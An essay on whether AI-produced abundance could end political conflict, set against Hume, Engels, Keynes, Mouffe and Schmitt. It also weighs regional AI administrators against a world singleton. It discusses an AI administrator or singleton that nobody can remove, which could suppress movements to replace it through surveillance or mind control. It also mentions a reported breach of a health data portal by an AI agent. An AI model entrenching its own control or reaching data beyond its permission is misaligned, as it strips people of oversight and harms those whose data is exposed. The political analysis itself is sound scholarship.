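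David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a world where nature provides everyone with more than they could want, and nobody has to work for it. Nobody there would bother with property, because anyone who lost something could reach out and pick up another just as good. Rules of justice would be useless, and Hume thought people have such rules only because they are useful. He pointed out that people already share air and water where both are plentiful. He added that where land is more abundant than water, people might treat water as property but not land.

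Hume was writing about property, but Friedrich Engels applied a similar idea to government in *Anti-Dühring* (1877). He argued that when work yields barely more than people need to survive, most people have to labour nearly all the time, and a small class freed from labour runs public affairs. That class exploits everyone else, and the state exists to hold them down. He thought modern industry could produce enough to make a ruling class unnecessary. Once society took over the means of production, the state would have nobody left to repress and would die out, and the "administration of things" would replace the government of persons.

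John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He expected that the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over, people would have to learn how to use their leisure, and economics would become a job for specialists, like dentistry.

Aaron Bastani updated the argument in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), which predicts that automation, solar power and other technologies will make labour, energy and food extremely cheap. Like Engels, he doesn't think technology will be enough, because private owners can keep cheap goods scarce to profit from them. He wants a popular movement to win elections and provide basic services free.

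Abundance could settle the dispute over the river. The farms need another 30 million cubic metres of water a year to return to their previous use. The region could leave that water in the valley and desalinate seawater for the greenhouses. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre, or 105 million kilowatt-hours a year. At €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost €10.5 million a year. If AI-designed power stations cut the price to €0.01, it would cost about €1 million, and hardly anyone would object to paying it.

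### Schmitt's world without politics

Mouffe doesn't think abundance could end antagonism. In *Agonistics*, she concludes from her theory of hegemony that emancipation can't be defined as achieving any form of "communism". Polis' *chantal mouffe about agonistic politics* (2011) quotes her earlier warning that the myth of a "transparent society, reconciled with itself" leads to totalitarianism. In her view, a group becomes hostile when it thinks another group threatens its identity, and such a threat need not involve material goods. She gives the example of Yugoslavia, where she says any difference, whether religious, ethnic or economic, could divide friends from enemies once the country began to break up.

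Yugoslavia is a weak counterexample to the abundance argument because it went through years of debt, unemployment and severe inflation before it broke up, and its richer republics resented subsidizing the poorer ones. A defender of abundance can also accept that antagonism always remains possible but argue that it would become very rare, since civil wars are already less common in rich countries than in poor ones.

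Schmitt conceded more than Mouffe does. Later in *The Concept of the Political*, he described a completely pacified world. It might contain every kind of competition and intrigue, but no conflict could require anyone to kill or die. It would therefore have no politics, only things like culture, economics, law and entertainment. He thought such a world was conceivable but said he didn't know whether it would ever arrive. The philosopher Leo Strauss, who reviewed the book in 1932, thought the word "entertainment" revealed Schmitt's disgust at a life without anything serious in it. But someone who has lived through a war might be very glad to have that life.

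Schmitt was more suspicious of people who claim to have left politics behind already. He wrote that calling an opponent political and oneself scientific or neutral is an unusually intense way of pursuing politics. The phrase "the administration of things" is open to this suspicion. The socialist writer Hal Draper traces it to Henri de Saint-Simon, an early French socialist, whose despotic schemes in practice meant administering men "as if they were things". Moving 30 million cubic metres of water also counts as administering a thing, even though it closes 600 farms.

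Engels's phrase covers only part of the Marxist position. *Whither the State?* argues that Marx and Engels had two largely separate ideas about ending the state. In the first, people would transform public participation and representation so that the state was no longer a force alien to society. In the second, government would gradually shrink to administration. Mouffe could accept much of the first idea, since it would give people more politics.

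### Which conflicts could abundance settle?

Whether abundance would help depends on what people are fighting over.

| Source of conflict | Example in the region | Likely effect of abundance |
|---|---|---|
| Material need | Water for crops | Could end the conflict if everyone gets a share |
| Positional goods | A house overlooking the river | Leaves the shortage and may raise the price |
| Values | Whether the valley should be farmland or forest | Removes arguments about cost but not the disagreement |
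| Membership | Who may settle in the region and share its wealth | Makes newcomers easier to support but gives more people a reason to come |
| Control of the AI | Who sets its objective | Makes control more valuable |

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods that are scarce by nature or because of social arrangements, or that lose value when too many people use them. Examples are top jobs, quiet beaches and degrees that impress employers because few people have them. When everyone in a crowd stands on tiptoe, nobody sees any better. Keynes had earlier distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from needs they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others, and he admitted that the desire for superiority might be insatiable.

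Suppose 1,000 households each want to rent one of 100 houses overlooking the river, and the houses go to the highest bidders. The winners have to outbid the household that comes 101st, so its bid roughly determines the rent. This household has an income of €50,000 a year and spends €40,000 on everything else, so it can bid €10,000. Now suppose AI raises every household's income tenfold. This household has €500,000 and can buy everything else it wants for €60,000, so it can bid €440,000. The rent has risen 44-fold while incomes have risen 10-fold, and 900 households still can't rent one of the houses.

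The region could allot the houses by lottery instead, but choosing between a lottery and an auction is a political decision. A convincing virtual view might satisfy some households. Status is less scarce than houses with a view, because people can compete at different things, and a poor chess player may be the best gardener in her street. Most positional conflicts are also fairly mild, and a household that loses an auction has lost to a competitor rather than an enemy. Political office is a more serious case, because rival parties can't all decide a country's policy, however rich it becomes.

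Conflicts of value can outlast the shortages that started them. For example, a valley's farms might recover from a water shortage, then lose their customers to cheap greenhouse food. The region could easily afford to support the farms, but other residents may now want the valley to return to forest, and the same field can't be both farm and forest. If the region had closed the farms when money was short, the farmers could have blamed the budget. Now it would be closing them only because it preferred forest, which the farmers might find more insulting.

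Hume's examples suggest that he saw some of these limits. He mentions religious fanatics in the English civil wars who thought that only the saints had a right to rule, a belief that more food would not have changed. He also notes that the poets who described a golden age imagined it without ambition and cruelty as well as storms, so they evidently didn't expect good harvests alone to make people peaceful.

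Abundance can also make a community guard its membership more closely. Kuwait spends its oil wealth on free health care, housing support and well-paid public jobs for its citizens. Foreigners make up most of the population, and about 100,000 stateless residents, known as the Bidoon, have spent decades seeking recognition as citizens. In 2024 the emir suspended parliament, and the government began revoking the citizenship of tens of thousands of people. Kuwait's wealth didn't cause all of this, but it greatly increases what people lose when their citizenship is revoked.

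### What happened in countries that grew rich?

Living standards in Britain and the United States have risen about as much as Keynes predicted, but working hours have not fallen to the fifteen a week he thought possible. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes this to inequality, because working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This supports Engels and Bastani's view that greater output doesn't by itself determine who benefits.

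The political scientist Ronald Inglehart studied how prosperity changes what people want from politics. From 1970 onwards, he asked survey respondents to choose the two most important of four national aims: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose order and prices materialists, and those who chose a say and free speech post-materialists. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people most value whatever was scarce when they were young. Materialists greatly outnumbered post-materialists among the oldest Western Europeans but not among the youngest, and post-materialists became more common as younger generations replaced older ones.

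In *Measuring Value Change in Western Industrialized Societies* (1991), Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt criticized the survey because its list included inflation but not unemployment. When unemployment replaced inflation as the main economic worry, people stopped choosing inflation and could look less materialist without caring any less about their economic security. Some of the apparent change in values may therefore have come from the survey's questions.

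If Inglehart was right, his findings support Keynes's expectation that people who feel secure turn their attention to other things. They are less encouraging for a defender of AI rule, because post-materialists also want more say in government. By making people richer, an AI administrator with final say might lead them to resent its rule.

Prosperity may also have changed what people fight about. Beck thought that the basic conflicts in rich societies had shifted from income, jobs and welfare benefits to who should prevent and control the risks that modern industry creates. Mouffe objects that he and Giddens ignored economic power, and that many environmental problems come from policies that put profit first. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Inglehart argued that the spread of liberal values had made older and more conservative people feel like strangers in their own countries,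 and that many of them turned to authoritarian populists such as Donald Trump. On this account, success in meeting material needs helped create a new conflict over values.

Armin Schäfer reanalysed Norris and Inglehart's European data in *Cultural Backlash? How (Not) to Explain the Rise of Authoritarian Populism* (2022). He found smaller differences between generations than they had claimed, and little evidence that older generations were the most likely to vote for such parties. Other researchers put more weight on economic causes. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, for instance, found in 2018 that Western European regions more exposed to competition from Chinese imports had moved further towards nationalist parties.

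The economic explanation is more favorable to believers in abundance, since it suggests that secure incomes might have prevented some of the hostility. It would also mean that rich countries haven't yet tested their argument, because most people there still depend on a job and can lose a home or a pension if the economy changes. Evidence from these countries can show that ordinary economic growth doesn't end political conflict, but not what would happen if everyone were ten times richer and nobody had to work, or how people who had never known insecurity would behave.

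In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a far wealthier world where machines can do practically everything better than people. He asks what would then give human life purpose, and discusses the desire for relative standing as one reason people might keep striving. But he deliberately assumes that humanity has already solved its main problems of safety and government, so the book can't show that abundance would solve them. Keynes's prediction also assumed no important wars, and he thought that avoiding "wars and civil dissensions" would partly determine how quickly abundance arrived.

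### Who controls the source of abundance?

Some people may enjoy power for its own sake, so domination could continue after it stopped serving an economic purpose, contrary to what Engels expected. Mouffe quotes Machiavelli's remark that the great like to order and oppress the people, who hate it. A machine that produced unlimited goods would not satisfy either group's wish, and anyone who controlled it could threaten to withhold what everyone else lived on.

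Hume described a similar relationship when he imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist them or make their resentment felt. He thought people should treat these creatures gently out of compassion but would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and the creatures would keep their possessions only with people's permission. He concluded that justice depends on a degree of equality. Anyone who thinks that even the weakest have rights will reject this conclusion, but it is still a fair warning about how the strong may behave. Under an AI administrator that nobody could remove, citizens might be extremely rich and still keep what they had only with the administrator's permission.

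Two works from 2025 explain why that permission might be less secure than it looks. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work, states have less reason to care what citizens want. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue can neglect their people.

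Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Its parliament decides how much of the oil money to spend. The residents of the region would therefore be wise to secure their power over the AI's objective before it makes them rich, while the people who run the AI still need their work and taxes.

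## Would one AI administrator for the whole world make matters worse?

Residents who failed to get that power could still leave the region, as long as other places had different governments. If one AI administrator ran the whole world, they would have nowhere else to go. Mouffe did not write about such a system, but she has long argued that a single dominant power is dangerous even when humans hold it.

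### Mouffe's case for several powers

In *On the Political*, Mouffe applies her account of domestic politics to the world. She thinks the United States and its allies came to control most international organizations after the Cold War, so people who rejected the Western model had no legitimate way to oppose it. She says terrorism has many causes but tends to flourish where people lack legitimate ways to dissent.

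Research on civil wars supports the general idea that exclusion makes violence more likely, but the timing of terrorist attacks doesn't fit Mouffe's example well. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists about 5,000 attacks in 1992 and fewer than 1,000 in 1998, when American dominance was close to its peak. Attacks rose steeply after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Mouffe could fairly blame that invasion on unchecked American power, but this would be a different argument from saying that a lack of channels for dissent leads to violence.

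Mouffe thinks every order is hegemonic, so she proposes to "pluralize" hegemony among several regional powers that balance one another. She saw early signs of this in China's rise and in regional groupings such as Mercosur in South America. In *Which world order* (2008), she complains that her opponents can't imagine the "good regime" taking different forms. She defended a multipolar world again in *Agonistics*.

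Each region would also have its own interpretation of human rights. Following Boaventura de Sousa Santos and Raimundo Panikkar, Mouffe treats these rights as the West's individualistic way of protecting human dignity, and suggests looking for whatever protects it in other cultures.

### What she takes from Schmitt

Schmitt wrote that a state that claims to fight for humanity is trying to "usurp a universal concept" and deny it to its opponent. He reasoned that if one side represents humanity, the other must be inhuman, and nothing limits what may be done to it. By contrast, he credited the older European law between states with restraining war for three centuries, because states did not treat their enemies as criminals.

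Mouffe takes her idea of a multipolar order largely from a 1952 article by Schmitt, which considered three ways the Cold War might end. One side might win and unify the world, the United States might supervise a new balance, or several independent blocs might balance one another under a new international law. Schmitt preferred the third but thought a false universalism was more likely.

Schmitt's history is selective. The old law did not prevent the Napoleonic Wars or the First World War, and it gave little protection to people in the colonies. The Nazi government, whose party Schmitt had joined, started the deadliest war in European history in the name of a race, not humanity. In 1939 he also proposed a *Großraum*, or "great space", in which one leading power would dominate a region and outsiders would have no right to intervene, and this idea served to justify German expansion. Claiming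 to fight for humanity may make a war crueller, but people can also fight without limits for much narrower causes.

### The quarrel with the cosmopolitans

Cosmopolitans want to extend democracy and rights beyond the state. David Held proposed a more representative UN Security Council, a second UN chamber, an international human rights court, and a military force to act against states that repeatedly violate rights. In the long run, he wanted an assembly with authority over global issues such as health and the environment. Daniele Archibugi, who worked with him, would keep nation-states and add a global level of representation.

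Mouffe asks who would decide which states were democratic enough to take part, and expects that the West would. She also doubts that citizens could control such institutions. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of liberal democracy, shared this doubt. He thought international organizations might be necessary, but he called them "bureaucratic bargaining systems" and thought people should acknowledge their harm to democracy.

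Mouffe objects to Habermas's appeal to rationality. He argued that human rights and popular sovereignty presuppose each other, and that Asian societies can't join in capitalist modernization without an individualistic legal order. Mouffe replies that this makes anyone who opposes liberal democracy seem backward. In *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar*, Mouffe (2010) also quotes Habermas's warning that if questions of justice can't rise above the competition between ways of life, the result is something very like Schmitt's view of politics.

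A case from 1986 supports both of them. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. A small country could win because the law was meant to bind every country, so universal law gave it the kind of legitimate channel Mouffe wants. But the United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, as Mouffe might have predicted.

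Hansen (2014), in *Multipolarity or cosmopolitanism?*, criticizes Mouffe from within the theory of hegemony. That theory does seem to give her little reason to prefer several regional orders to a single world order, since a regional order would be hegemonic too. Her better reason is the practical one that people can play several powers off against one another.

### A government with no outside

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could all qualify. Voters in a world republic might still be able to dismiss its leaders, so the agonistic objection doesn't apply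 to every singleton. It applies most strongly to an AI singleton whose objective nobody can change.

Bostrom points out that when one state goes bad, others limit the damage in several ways. A good singleton might preserve different societies within itself to reduce the danger, but this would restore only some of those checks.

| Check on a bad government | AI administrator of one region | World administrator with uniform rules | World administrator that lets regions differ |
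|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals overtake it | Possible | No | Only one region overtakes another |
| Outsiders intervene | Possible | No | No |
| People emigrate | If a neighbour admits them | No | Yes, but under the same administrator |
| People copy a better model | Possible | No | Only as far as the administrator allows |

If the region's administrator closes the upper valley's farms, the farmers can point to a neighbouring region that kept its farms and is doing well. Under uniform world rule, they would have only the administrator's forecast of what would have happened if the farms had stayed open. The administrator's supporters couldn't compare it with any other government either.

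The farmers' blockade would also look worse, because a world administrator could describe it as an attack on the welfare of all humanity, not just of the region. This needn't lead to the cruelty Schmitt feared. A world government would have no foreign enemies to fight, so it would deal with its opponents through the police, and they would usually be better off as suspects with lawyers than as soldiers under fire.

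The greater danger would be to people who wanted to replace the administrator. A singleton can by definition prevent threats to its supremacy, and even a peaceful movement to replace it might count as a threat. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanent. Mouffe expects suppressed conflict to return, but under such a government it might never do so.

### The case for a single authority

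Several independent AI powers could be worse than one. Each might prefer that everyone test new systems carefully, yet skip the tests for fear that a rival would get ahead. They might also go to war. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve such coordination problems, which many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could also stop one state from using a technological lead to dominate everyone else.

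Historical evidence is mixed on which distribution of power among states is most peaceful. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1964 that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several, and William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a single dominant power is safer still. But Nuno Monteiro calculated in 2011 that the first two decades of American dominance accounted for more than 25% of the country's time at war, though they made up less than 10% of its history. Great powers may have avoided fighting one another while the strongest fought weaker states.

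The number of powers matters differently for different dangers. Suppose each power has a 1% chance every year of accidentally releasing an engineered disease that spreads everywhere. Over 20 years, the chance of a release is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

with one power and

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

with five. A race might raise the 1%, but so might a lack of rivals able to expose a careless government.

Now suppose the danger is tyranny, and any government has a 20% chance of becoming tyrannical. If five governments rule equal shares of the world's population, the average person faces the same 20% risk as under one. But if the five governments' risks are independent, the chance that everybody lives under tyranny falls from 20% to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Refugees would then almost always have a freer place to go, though it might not admit them. So the case for one authority is stronger for disasters that cross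 every border than for everyday government.

### Regions have minorities too

Regional powers can oppress people as thoroughly as a global one. *Carl Schmitt and the Putin Regime* discusses the ideal of a multipolar world as a central element of Russian geopolitical thought, together with Schmitt's *Großraum*. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows what can happen to people whom a powerful neighbour regards as part of its own space. That year, the UN human rights office reported that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. César Eduardo Santos also questions Mouffe's regional blocs and alternative democracies by looking at how they have worked.

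Mouffe makes the problem harder by rejecting separate legal systems for ethnic or religious groups within a democracy, with rare exceptions such as indigenous peoples. Her reason is good, since citizens need a common law to be equal. But a culture that dominates a region could then have its own version of rights, while minorities there could not. If each region also had an AI administrator with final say, Mouffe's multipolar world would contain several places where opponents had no legitimate channel for dissent.

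Similar questions arise about whose values AI systems spread. *Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared a GPT model's answers to a values survey with those of people in many countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (r = −0.70). *Beyond Preference Aggregation* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) describes a kind of colonialism in AI alignment. Companies pay workers in countries such as Kenya, sometimes less than $2 an hour, to rate models' answers, while people elsewhere decide what counts as a good answer.

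Zhang and Lu offer a theoretical argument rather than new evidence, and a gap between a model's answers and those of a country's people doesn't prove that anyone is imposing values. They also warn against treating "Western societies" or "Global South users" as fixed blocs with one set of preferences. A well-paid programmer and an insecurely employed content moderator in the same country may experience AI very differently. The warning also applies to Mouffe's regions, because training one model on "Asian values" and another on "European values" would leave dissenters in both places to argue against an official account of their own values.

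### Could a world authority stick to catastrophes?

A defender of global coordination could propose an authority that prevents engineered pandemics, nuclear war and uncontrolled AI, and leaves everything else to states. Bostrom allows for a similar authority, a singleton that enforces only a few background conditions and is almost invisible in daily life.

This would escape much of Mouffe's argument, because it wouldn't rank farms against greenhouses and hardly anyone wants a pandemic. But people would still disagree about smaller risks. Suppose a biology model would speed up cancer treatment but raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic by 1 in 10,000. A dying patient and a healthy one could reasonably disagree about whether to allow it, and somebody would have to decide. Mouffe quotes Schmitt's remark that everything depends on who decides what peace, disarmament and security are.

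Nuclear treaties offer a precedent. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they have no authority over farming or taxes. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only five states as nuclear powers, and the same five can veto enforcement in the Security Council. India has never signed the treaty and calls it discriminatory. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

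If states can leave a world authority for AI, a determined state may escape its control. If they can't, the authority needs enough power to overcome any state, and could use that power to expand its mandate. States could reduce this second danger by listing the catastrophes the authority may act on, making its mandate expire unless they renew it, and leaving enforcement to humans. An AI that detected violations would then be only an adviser. An AI enforcer that nobody could overrule would be much harder to defend, even if it were allowed to act on only a few kinds of catastrophe.

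### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments are discussing far less than a single AI administrator for the world. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two governments to notify each other of incidents rather than govern AI comprehensively. One of them, Paul Triolo, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to warn each other.

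The United States and China don't even share a name for the subject. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing merely "respects the US side's wording". After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Earlier that week, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips.

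In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI progress and for governments to cooperate globally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier".

These are existing and proposed agreements between states. They are not steps towards a world administrator, since neither government has given up its final say to the other or to an AI, and either can withdraw. They resemble the old European law Schmitt admired, under which rivals accepted each other's existence and tried to limit the damage from their conflicts.

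Two powers are also fewer than the several Mouffe wants. Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there (VOA), but Australia is not a party to the US–China channel. China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). That would give countries like Australia a seat, although China and the United States would keep their vetoes in the Security Council.
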